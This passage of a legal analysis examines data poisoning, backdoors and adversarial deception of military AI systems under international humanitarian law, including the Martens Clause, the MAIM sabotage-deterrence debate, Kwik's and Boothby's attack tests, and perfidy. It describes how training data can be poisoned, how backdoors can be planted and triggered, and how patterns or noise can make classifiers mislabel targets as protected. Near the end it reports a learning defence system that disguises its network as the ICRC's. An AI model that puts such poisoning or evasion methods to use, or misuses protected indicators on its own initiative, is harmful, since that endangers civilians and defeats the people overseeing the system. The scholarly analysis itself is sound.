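White also explains why older thinking about sabotage doesn't transfer easily to data poisoning. Poisoning the petrol of an armoured vehicle in peacetime soon causes a breakdown in that one vehicle, with few consequences for civilians. Poisoned data may cause harm years later and in many systems, some of them civilian.

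White proposes to revive the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who drafted it for the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It provides that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no treaty rule applies. He would ask whether corrupting a dataset foreseeably undermines civilian systems or an army's future compliance with IHL, and whether that is compatible with basic humanitarian principles. The relevant factors would include how essential the affected system is and whether the damage is reversible.

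This approach would distinguish between two ways of poisoning the dataset that the other tests treat alike. Images that make a model overlook tanks would probably pass, but images that make it confuse ambulances with troop carriers would not. Images likely to end up in a hospital's diagnostic model might also fail. The clause would hardly apply to the sabotaged training run, which mainly costs a company money.

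White acknowledges the obvious objection that the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict and so does not apply until that law does. He replies that the clause's text refers to cases not covered by existing rules, not to war as such, and that the International Court of Justice drew on it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Neither point is strong. The original text opens with "Until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued" and goes on to protect populations and belligerents. The court cited the clause while discussing how the law of armed conflict applies to a new weapon.

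White's fallback argument is that the clause at least shows how poorly a strict division between war and peace suits this kind of conduct. That is a fair criticism of the law, but it gives a government lawyer no rule to apply. White concedes that the clause provides no bright lines and doesn't solve attribution.

He also names Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, among writers who place data poisoning in a legal gap. Her article, *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), gives little support for this. It reports on an expert panel about AI-enabled cyber operations during war and concludes that the question "is not where the law is lacking" but whether states will set up careful processes to follow it. The article treats poisoning as a danger that the user of an AI system must guard against. A commander must consider whether someone has tampered with the training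 data, and a state that automates its estimates of civilian harm must protect the data behind them.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since the panel did not examine what states may do before a war. But the panel's approach has a practical advantage in the case of the poisoned dataset, because the victim has a duty to check its model whether or not anyone finds the poisoner.

### The argument for using poison

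Some writers see the gap as an opportunity. Major Aaron Conti, another US Army lawyer, argues in Articles of War that the United States should poison the training data of adversaries' military AI as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. Covert action means activity abroad that the government does not acknowledge. The president must approve it in a written finding and notify Congress. Conti expects poisoning to be cheap for the attacker and expensive for the victim, which has to screen all its training data. Even the suspicion of poisoning might make an army distrust its targeting software and return to slower human decisions.

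Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime but wants planners to follow its principles as policy. Distinction would mean corrupting models that recognise military vehicles and leaving civilian systems alone. Proportionality would mean confining the fault to clearly military situations, so that a model does not malfunction among civilians. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage, which Conti describes as a statistical increase in the adversary's errors rather than a guarantee of them.

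These limits go beyond what international law clearly requires. They would be hard to keep when poisoning a public dataset, because the poisoner can't control who downloads the images. Conti also considers placing people close to the adversary's own development work, which would be more selective but much riskier.

Title 50 determines only whether an operation is authorised under US law. A finding may not authorise a violation of the Constitution or of US statutes, but Title 50 does not mention international law in setting this limit. An authorised operation can therefore still breach another country's sovereignty.

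Conti acknowledges that poisoning carries risks. The United States is particularly exposed to it, because its military and contractors rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might keep using a model it knows to be faulty and, if the model killed civilians, blame the Americans with some justification. Poisoning might also erode trust in AI systems worldwide. Conti thinks protecting American troops outweighs these risks. That judgement depends heavily on who would suffer more if poisoning became common, and his own account of American dependence on outside data suggests that it could be the United States.

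### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a different case for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every rival, or might lose control of it, with disastrous results for everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and a state that expected this would have less reason to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

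The proposal includes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the lower steps and escalate only if the rival continued. To keep the system stable, the proposal recommends that governments discuss what would provoke them, allow inspections, and build data centres away from cities.

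Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if China can steal the weights of leading models, it may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. A commenter on the article who defends MAIM describes theft as arguably a form of sabotage itself, because it narrows the gap between rivals.

The sabotaged training run would sit on the lowest rung, and it shows a weakness in the scheme, because a company that blames its own engineers has lost months of work but received no warning. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this kind of deterrence does not depend on attribution, because the general risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur might be. That works only if developers believe the risk is real, so at least some operations would have to become known.

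#### Detection

A state must know that a dangerous project exists before it can try to stop it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed relatively little hardware. A false alarm could lead a government to sabotage an ordinary cloud-computing project, and a missed signal could let a rival gain a permanent lead. Arnold adds that monitoring a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets to win, so it could provoke a crisis.

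Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that their scheme would reduce it through inspections. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into verification later. That would resolve the circularity if espionage proved good enough in the early years, which Arnold disputes.

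#### Red lines

Nuclear deterrence has a trigger everyone can recognise, a missile launch. AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the point when a large fleet of AI systems carries out AI research with no human involvement. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from there, which would leave time to intervene. Abecassis objects that it could come much faster, and that a line drawn so late leaves almost no room for error. He would draw it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

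Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining how destructive it must be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, and vague threats are less useful against conduct that a rival can carry out in secret and describe as ordinary product development.

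#### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, because developers monitor training closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other, and both kept going.

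Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its AI project, because it would lose roughly as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and may choose less alarming methods.

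*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missiles would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and suggests that states could increase both. This advice is uncomfortable for a company that must also keep its weights from criminals and terrorists, who may learn of any weakness left open to a rival's intelligence service.

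#### Escalation

The state under attack might retaliate more severely than expected. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to severe non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders knew this, they could ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race without any agreed escalation ladder would be more dangerous, because frightened governments would improvise.

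Both sides assume that leaders would see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. James Fearon, a contributor to the RAND collection, thinks AI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which would make that fear exaggerated. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so an exaggerated fear could still start a war.

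Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later assigned probabilities to the argument. It gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate that MAIM depends on several uncertain events all happening.

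#### Legality

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state pursuing total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They suggest that this pursuit could count as an act of war, and expect norms to shift as governments come to understand the stakes.

Under current law, the critics have the stronger argument. The Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an actual or imminent attack. They were writing about AI research in general, and a project close to superintelligence would be a harder case. But a government claiming self-defence would still have to argue that building a technology is itself an attack, and most states have resisted much narrower claims about weapons programmes.

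Sabotage threatened as a deterrent is easier to condemn than secret sabotage. A state that sabotages a rival's project secretly and makes no demands can dispute whether it coerced anyone, but a state that announces it will cripple the project unless the rival stops is openly trying to dictate a choice. If it threatens missile strikes, the ban on threats of force also applies, even before any launch.

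RAND researchers have since proposed ways to manage the race without threats of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry able to withstand attack and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who leads the race. Their plan would remove the vulnerabilities that MAIM requires states to keep.

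## Interfering with an enemy's AI weapons in war

IHL applies once an armed conflict begins, and its strictest rules depend on whether an act counts as an "attack". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". Under this definition, a soldier who fires from a trench at advancing troops is attacking them. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept many of its targeting rules as customary law.

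Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality requires it to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions, which under Article 57 include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians.

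An army has fewer duties in a military operation that is not an attack. It must still take constant care to spare civilians and direct its operations only against military objectives, but it does not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. An army that paints a truck to fool an enemy drone therefore has to weigh the two only if painting the truck is an attack.

Computer code, like paint, is not violent in itself, so lawyers have had to decide when a cyber operation is an attack. Most look at its effects. *Twenty Years On* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020), by three lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports broad agreement that an operation expected to cause death, injury or physical damage qualifies. The ICRC, which promotes and interprets international humanitarian law (IHL), would also include an operation that disables a computer without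 physically damaging it, but some states dispute this.

### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

Suppose a pattern on the defender's trucks makes an enemy drone fire at a bus queue. The drone's operator can blame the defender, and the defender can reply that it never fired. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, warns that each side may regard the other as the attacker. Neither would then carry out an attacker's duties, and civilians would suffer.

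The traditional view favours the defender: deceiving the enemy is a lawful ruse, and whoever drops a bomb remains responsible for it even if a deception sends it astray. But it would be strange to call an army merely a defender when it uses deception to attack through the enemy's weapon. Kwik imagines an army that hands out patterned bags at a market so that its opponent's defence turret will shoot the villagers.

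Under Kwik's test, using the pattern is an attack if the defender wanted the weapon to hit something, whether enemy troops or civilians. It is also an attack if the defender had no such aim but could reasonably foresee death, injury or damage, even if the defender could not tell who would suffer it. The table applies the test to five aims a defender might have.

| What the defender wants the enemy weapon to do | Is the defender the attacker? |
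|---|---|
| Hit the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Waste its fire on anything except the defender's forces | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make any kind of mistake, so that the enemy stops trusting it | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the defender's forces | Usually no |

A defender who counts as the attacker must check that whatever the weapon will hit is a lawful target, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and reduce that harm where possible, for instance by using the pattern only when few civilians are nearby.

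Harm is harder to foresee when the defender acts early and has little control over the result. Kwik imagines an army that poisons an enemy weapon to make it quicker to fire, but the enemy won't use the weapon until the following month. The army can't estimate civilian casualties for a battle that nobody has planned yet, so Kwik would not call the poisoning an attack, though it might breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is much more likely to count as an attack, because the army that planted it chooses when to trigger it and knows roughly what the weapon will do.

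### The painted trucks in three versions

In the mildest case, the drone fails to recognise the painted trucks and returns to base. The paint has hurt nobody, so Kwik would not treat its use as an attack. Some lawyers define hostilities broadly enough to include anything that impairs the enemy's military capacity, and they might call it an attack if the pattern blinded a whole fleet of drones. That classification would make little difference, because a weapon that fires less puts fewer civilians at risk.

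A miss is more serious if the drone has already fired and the pattern only spoils its aim, because the missile will still hit something. A defender who does this in open desert can expect the missile to hit sand, but one who does it in a town can expect some harm to residents and becomes the attacker under Kwik's test.

Now suppose the pattern diverts the drone onto a bus station that the defender knows is full of civilians. If the defender chose the bus station as the target, it has directed an attack at civilians. Article 51 forbids that whatever the military advantage, and the officers responsible may have committed a war crime. If the defender did not care where the missile went but knew it would hit the bus station, Kwik still treats the defender as the attacker. The defender must then judge whether the expected deaths would be excessive compared with the value of saving the trucks.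 The distinction is thin, though, because an army that knows exactly where a missile will land has more or less chosen the place.

Paint alone can't normally take over a drone completely, but it could trigger a backdoor that the defender had planted earlier. The drone, and every other drone running the same model, might then attack its own side when it detects the painted trucks. The defender's hackers could also seize the controls directly. In either case the defender becomes the attacker and takes on all of an attacker's duties, but it may use the drone against enemy soldiers.

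The Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 guide to parts of the law of armed conflict, also holds a hijacker responsible for a weapon, according to the degree and duration of the hijacker's control. It is more lenient than Kwik towards someone who can foresee that their interference will make a weapon indiscriminate but does not want that result. It still treats the weapon's owner as the attacker, and says only that the person interfering may have breached the more general duties to protect civilians. When two sides are struggling for control of a weapon, the manual accepts that holding either responsible may be impossible.

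### Boothby on deflection and control

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, returned to the problem in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (August 2026). He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause death or damage on the enemy's side. If the state only deflects the missile, without directing it at anything else, he finds it difficult to call that an attack. The state that fired the missile is still the one committing violence. Boothby calls these thoughts preliminary and leaves open the many cases between deflection and control.

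Boothby and Kwik agree about the hijacked drone and the drone that returns to base. They would probably also agree about the bus station if the defender chose to send the missile there, because that would be directing it at another target. They differ over a convoy that drives through a crowded city using a pattern to throw missiles off course, without choosing where they will land. Under Boothby's approach, the drone's operator remains the attacker because the convoy has only deflected the missiles. Under Kwik's approach, the convoy becomes the attacker if it could foresee missiles landing among residents.

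Kwik goes further because people often can't see these patterns. Even a careful operator may have no way of noticing one before the drone fires. If only the operator has to weigh the harm to civilians, nobody will weigh it when the defender alone knows it is coming.

But this asks a lot of soldiers who are trying not to be killed, since they would have to predict the behaviour of an enemy weapon whose software they have never seen. Often, as Kwik notes, they can't check what the weapon has classified them as. If they can't predict the harm, it isn't foreseeable and they are not attackers, so in practice the duty would fall mainly on armies that test their patterns thoroughly. That gives an army some reason not to test. The requirement that harm be *reasonably* foreseeable limits this evasion but probably doesn't prevent it.

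Article 49's wording also poses a difficulty for Kwik, because it refers to violence "against the adversary", whereas a defender that sends a missile into its own city harms its own people. Kwik recalls that British deception in the Second World War, presumably meant to draw bombs away from military targets, led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If the British could foresee this, his test would seem to make Britain the attacker of its own citizens. Boothby's approach avoids that odd result, but it would also leave the British with no duty to weigh the harm to residents.

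Both approaches are hard to apply after the fact, because they depend on what the defender intended or knew. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technique. A backdoor gives its user so much control that the result was almost certainly deliberate, while a pattern that only lowers accuracy is much weaker evidence of intent or knowledge. The drone's operator is probably the only party who can examine the weapon afterwards, so Kwik urges operators to keep good records. He accepts that evidence will often be missing or secret, and says his test is mainly for armies that want to follow the law.

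A deflected missile may also land in a third country. Boothby leaves open whether the state that fired it, the state that deflected it, or both would then have broken the UN Charter's ban on force. He notes that electronic warfare is already making missiles miss their targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### Precautions on both sides

A defender still has duties to civilians even if it does not count as an attacker. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Each side should try to move them away from military objectives and avoid placing those objectives in densely populated areas. An army with patterned trucks could drive them around a town instead of through it, or warn the residents.

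The duty of constant care in Article 57 also protects civilians whom the defender does not control. Kwik thinks that general duties like this one would forbid using a pattern if it were blatantly obvious that it would make the enemy weapon attack people indiscriminately in a crowded street. This is a weaker safeguard than proportionality, which also requires an army to consider less obvious harm.

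The drone's operator has duties whichever side is the attacker, because one side's breach does not release the other from its obligations. If the operator is the attacker, it must do everything feasible to keep the drone reliable against known kinds of interference. If the drone has become the defender's weapon, the operator must still monitor it and intervene if it starts to endanger civilians. Some of the necessary checks belong in the legal review that states carry out before fielding a new weapon.

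Kwik holds the operator responsible only for interference that it could have foreseen and identified. A military that trains on unchecked data can hardly argue that poisoning was unforeseeable. He notes that the Pentagon has used online gig workers to label data for a drone project, which gives outsiders a way to influence the training. A military has a much better defence if it took every reasonable step and still missed a well-hidden backdoor.

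Civilians could therefore die without anyone having broken these rules if the defender could not foresee what its pattern would do and the operator could not have detected it.

### Whether data is an object

An attack on a dataset may not damage anything physical, which makes the rules on distinction harder to apply. These rules protect civilian "objects", and there is no consensus on whether digital data is one, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Should civilian data be considered protected "objects" under international humanitarian law?*. If data is an object, an army that erases a city's land registry during a war has unlawfully attacked a civilian object. Otherwise, the erasure breaks the rules on attacks only if it has a physical effect or stops a system from working.

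CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, an analysis from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists Denmark, Chile and Israel among the states that say data is not an object. Supporters of this view argue that the protocol's drafters would have understood "object" to mean something material, visible and tangible. Israel's statement, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, adds that people have always understood the word this way in every domain of war.

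The ICRC argued in a 2019 position paper that deleting or tampering with essential civilian data could harm civilians more than destroying physical objects. It found the idea that international humanitarian law permits this hard to reconcile with the law's purpose, and said that records should not lose protection just because they have moved from paper to computers. France holds that the principle of distinction protects content such as bank and medical records, and Norway treats data in general as an object.

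At a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, Thanapat Chatinakrob proposed giving data the same protection as physical infrastructure when it does a comparable job (NUS CIL, *AI Manual Workshop*, 2026). Data that keeps a power grid running would qualify, but a forgotten backup of old emails probably would not. Chatinakrob admits that data with both military and civilian uses remains a problem.

States that say data is not an object still give it some protection. Israel points out that armies must respect medical units whether or not an operation is an attack. The Government of Denmark (2023) includes essential civilian data in the duty of constant care. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* adds that even an operation short of an attack may be directed only against military objectives. The main protection civilian data loses on this view is therefore protection from side effects, because an army that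 corrupts military data does not have to weigh the incidental damage to civilian data.

States disagree about whether data is an object under the law of war, and this affects when they may poison an enemy's training data. If a dataset contains only pictures of tanks and the enemy uses it only to train targeting models, states on both sides of the dispute would probably accept it as a lawful target. If civilian researchers also use the dataset to train a model that guides rescue robots, a state that regards data as an object would have to consider the harm to the researchers. A state that doesn't regard data as an object would still have a duty of constant care, but it would have to consider that harm only if it expected physical consequences.

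Even if data is an object, adding false images to a collection may not count as damaging it, because the original images are still there. Copying model weights is even less likely to count, because the owner's file does not change.

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, by UNIDIR researchers Biggio and Kastelic (2026), examines the consequences of states' different interpretations of "attack" and "data". One likely consequence is friction within alliances. Denmark and Norway, both NATO members, could disagree about whether the rules on attacks apply to a particular operation.

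### Corrupting the data behind targeting decisions

Armies also use AI in decision-support systems, which analyse information and recommend actions to people. The best known is the US military's Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that it enabled a US Army corps to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

Military AI systems depend on large amounts of data. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that this makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. The paper notes that the United States has used Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

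Civilian data is at risk because armies use so much of it. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Maven's sources include satellites, the military's own drones, social media and data brokers, which are companies that trade in records about people, such as the locations of their phones. An enemy could therefore try to mislead Maven by posting fake pictures of troop movements or selling false location records to a broker, without entering a military network.

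False records could also mislead civilians, such as a relief agency that uses phone locations to find displaced families, or lead an army to strike the wrong place. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that corrupted data can lead to misidentified targets and more harm to civilians even when a human is formally in control. A team of 20 also has fewer people who might notice a problem than a team of 2,000 had.

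Under Kwik's test, a defender can be responsible for a strike even if an enemy operator approved it. If a defender distorts what an operator sees so that he approves a strike on his own base, Kwik treats the defender as the attacker. The test applies less clearly to a defender that floods social media with false information in the hope of causing general confusion, because the defender may not know which strikes will go wrong, or whether any will. Broad corruption of data is therefore less likely to trigger the rules on attacks than a single targeted deception, although it may affect far more people.

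An army that uses civilian data may also weaken that data's legal protection. Under Article 52, a civilian object becomes a military objective if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage. If data is an object, a broker's location records could meet this test once an army uses them to find targets. The enemy could then lawfully attack the records, but would still have to weigh the harm to civilians who rely on them.

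Corrupting an enemy's information can also make it harder for the enemy to obey the law. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, writes that timely and accurate information is often critical to meeting an army's legal obligations (Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*). For example, an army with a corrupted map of a city will find it harder to avoid hitting schools. Yet false intelligence is among the oldest lawful ruses, and a rule against misleading an enemy's analysts would be a large change in the law. A narrower restriction would fit existing duties better. The duty of constant care could require an army to avoid corrupting data that the enemy uses to recognise civilians, while leaving it free to corrupt data about tanks.

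### The manual on AI in warfare

The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* is meant to give guidance on many of these questions. A group of lawyers led by Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts has been drafting it at West Point since January 2025. Schmitt and Watts expect the project to extend into 2027, while NUS CIL gives 2028 as the manual's date. Kwik is on the drafting team, and Watts has named vulnerabilities in AI systems as one of the main challenges the group is examining.

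The manual will not bind states or create new law. Watts wants it to include a broad range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one position. It may therefore describe both Kwik's and Boothby's approaches to the convoy in the crowded city, and an army would still have to choose between them.

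## Faking protected status to deceive an AI system

An army that paints its trucks so that an enemy drone overlooks them has usually done nothing unlawful. The law is much stricter if the paint makes the drone mistake the trucks for ambulances and the army uses the resulting pause to kill. Soldiers spare ambulances and people under a white flag because they can usually trust those signs, and every betrayal gives them a reason to shoot next time.

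### The elements of perfidy

Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that IHL protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that confidence. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* lists four conditions that an act must meet to fall under the customary version of the ban. The protection must come from IHL itself. The act must invite the adversary's confidence in that protection, and the perpetrator must intend to betray that confidence. Finally, someone on the other side must die or be injured as a result, so the ban doesn't cover a trick that only destroys property.

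The first condition excludes some deadly deceptions. In one incident in CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, an army hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two sides. Enemy pilots sent to bomb the army's artillery call off the strike because the target looks like their own troops, and the artillery goes on killing. This is not perfidy, because IHL does not protect soldiers from their own side's fire. It may break a separate ban on using the enemy's insignia, if a symbol on a screen counts as insignia.

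States disagree about how much harm the ban requires. The United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, accept that customary law forbids perfidious killing and wounding but not perfidious capture. The ICRC thinks that custom forbids capture too. Soldiers who dress as civilians to seize an enemy officer alive would break Article 37, but on the American and Israeli reading they would not break customary law. The Lieber Institute's *Israeli Hostage Rescue Mission and Perfidy* (2024) supports that reading and adds that failed attempts are not covered. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol includes attempts, and the Tallinn Manual 2.0 reports that its experts could not agree on whether attempts count.

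Article 37 also permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without inviting trust in legal protection. The article lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Paint that prevents a drone from detecting a truck counts as camouflage under this rule.

Article 38 separately forbids any improper use of the red cross, the white flag and other recognised emblems, signs and signals. It applies even if nobody is harmed and there is no intent to betray. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives the example of an army that sends a few soldiers out under a white flag only to delay the enemy. Nobody is hurt, so the ban on perfidy does not apply, but the army has still misused the flag.

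### The convoy that pretends to be medical

White and colleagues describe a scenario in which a convoy of unmanned vehicles travels a contested road at dusk. The vehicles broadcast recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move as a medical evacuation would, and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The enemy's surveillance AI labels them medical and recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label. Minutes later the vehicles release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), which kill some of the defenders.

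Most of the conditions for perfidy are easy to meet here. IHL protects medical vehicles, and the defenders died because their weapons did not fire. White and colleagues assess the intent of the people who designed or directed the convoy, which avoids the question of whether software can have intent. If the munitions had destroyed only unmanned weapons, the ban on perfidy would not have applied. This limit could matter more as armies replace soldiers with machines.

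Confidence is the difficult condition because Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, whereas a classifier turns sensor readings into a score for each label. In the convoy scenario, no officer sees the label. If an officer had read "medical" on a screen and ordered the weapons to hold fire, the convoy would have deceived a person, and both readings of the article would lead to the same result. The officer would not have to be among those killed. In the Tallinn Manual's example, an email offering surrender leads a commander to send a unit into an ambush.

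#### The human reading

Price argues that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, because computers have no beliefs and an adversary is a person or a group of people. The wording of criminal law supports him, since both the American offence of perfidy and the International Criminal Court's definition refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

Price was responding to a case in the Tallinn Manual in which malware enters an enemy official's pacemaker by posing as an update from the manufacturer, then kills the official. Most of the manual's experts considered this perfidy, but a minority thought that only a human can have the confidence that perfidy betrays. Price agrees with the minority, though he acknowledges that the result looks arbitrary. The attack is perfidy if the official has to tap "accept" on a phone before the update installs, but not if the pacemaker installs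 it automatically.

Price defends the distinction by appealing to the rule's two purposes. The rule lets enemies trust one another enough to negotiate, and it protects civilians by assuring soldiers that nobody may lawfully exploit their restraint. He argues that tricking a pacemaker affects neither purpose. Armies may also lawfully use stolen enemy passwords, because the other side is expected to guard them, and Price thinks armies should guard their computer systems in the same way. He adds that nearly all malware hides by resembling civilian software, so states would ignore a rule that treated this as perfidy.

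#### The functional reading

White and colleagues argue that if a system holds fire because it has classified something as protected, it has in effect relied on the signal. They treat such a system as an extension of the people whose decisions it replaces, and conclude that Article 37 already covers the convoy. In 2024 Kwik, one of the three, had instead preferred to read "adversary" as meaning a human, and thought that machines merely execute their programming.

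Price's reading of the text is stronger, which would matter a great deal in a criminal trial. But his objections apply less well to the convoy than to the pacemaker. He points out that a pacemaker doesn't accept an update because of its legal status. The surveillance AI, however, sorts vehicles by legal status because its owner built it to apply the law. Price also says that commanders remain responsible for decisions about protection even if a computer makes the assessment. If so, whoever deceives the computer arguably deceives the commander.

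The convoy probably breaks the law on either reading, at least if its state has joined the Protocol. Article 18 extends the rules on misuse of the emblem to distinctive signals, so broadcasting a recognised medical code from an armed vehicle is unlawful whether a person or an AI system receives it. The dispute over confidence still affects how serious the offence is, because perfidious use of a protective sign is a war crime, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains.

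Article 38 can also apply where nobody planned a deception. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error. It might find in its data that hackers attack the ICRC's systems less often, and so disguise the network as the ICRC's. This is not perfidy, because the operators intended no betrayal and the disguise hurts nobody, but Kwik and Wiese think it would still be misuse of a protected indicator.

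### Signals that only a machine would recognise

The convoy could also broadcast a signal that sounds like random noise but makes the enemy's model output "medical". This is an evasion attack designed to produce a protected label. Price mentions a similar example, a sticker that people can't see but a weapon would classify as a red cross.

The table compares four methods, assuming that no human checks the label and that people die in the attack that follows.

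| How the convoy makes the system hold fire | Perfidy on the functional reading? | Perfidy on the human reading? | Misuse of a protective signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts recognised medical codes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moves like a medical convoy, without any codes | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Broadcasts noise that the model labels "medical" | Yes, if deliberate | No | Probably not |
| Uses a pattern that makes the model detect nothing | No | No | No |

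The choice of reading matters most for the noise. No treaty recognises it as a signal, so Article 38 offers little help. White and colleagues would still call its use perfidy if the attacker engineered the noise to obtain protected treatment and then exploited that treatment. They consider the effect much like that of showing a false emblem.

Price's comparison with passwords is more persuasive here than for the transponder codes. He explains that flags and emblems need legal protection because they don't work if armies hide them or keep changing them. The same is true of a medical code that every army must recognise. But only one army's model classifies the noise as "medical", because of a flaw in its training, and that army can retrain the model without affecting real ambulances. However, it may not find the flaw. After losing soldiers to a supposed medical convoy, it might instead make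 its weapons less likely to classify any vehicle as medical, and real patients would then suffer.

Price would widen the ban on misusing emblems to include images meant to make a machine detect an emblem. This would cover the invisible sticker and avoid the argument about confidence. To cover the noise as well, states would have to extend the ban beyond images, perhaps to any input designed to produce a protected label.

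Under either approach, it would be hard to prove what the attacker knew or intended. An attacker who tests patterns against a captured drone may learn only that a pattern stops it from firing, not whether its model identifies an ambulance or an empty road. The same pattern could therefore be camouflage when one army uses it and perfidy when another does, depending on what each knew. A state could also claim that its own AI found the trick without anyone intending it. White and colleagues expect that investigators would need access to the attacking system and its design history to test such a claim, and a state at war is unlikely to grant it.

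### The compliance paradox

The more reliably a military AI respects protective signs, the easier it is to exploit, which White and colleagues call the compliance paradox. A system that always holds fire when it detects a white flag is more predictable than a tired sentry, who may or may not believe the flag. An enemy can test fakes on the system until one works, then copy that fake to every vehicle in its fleet.

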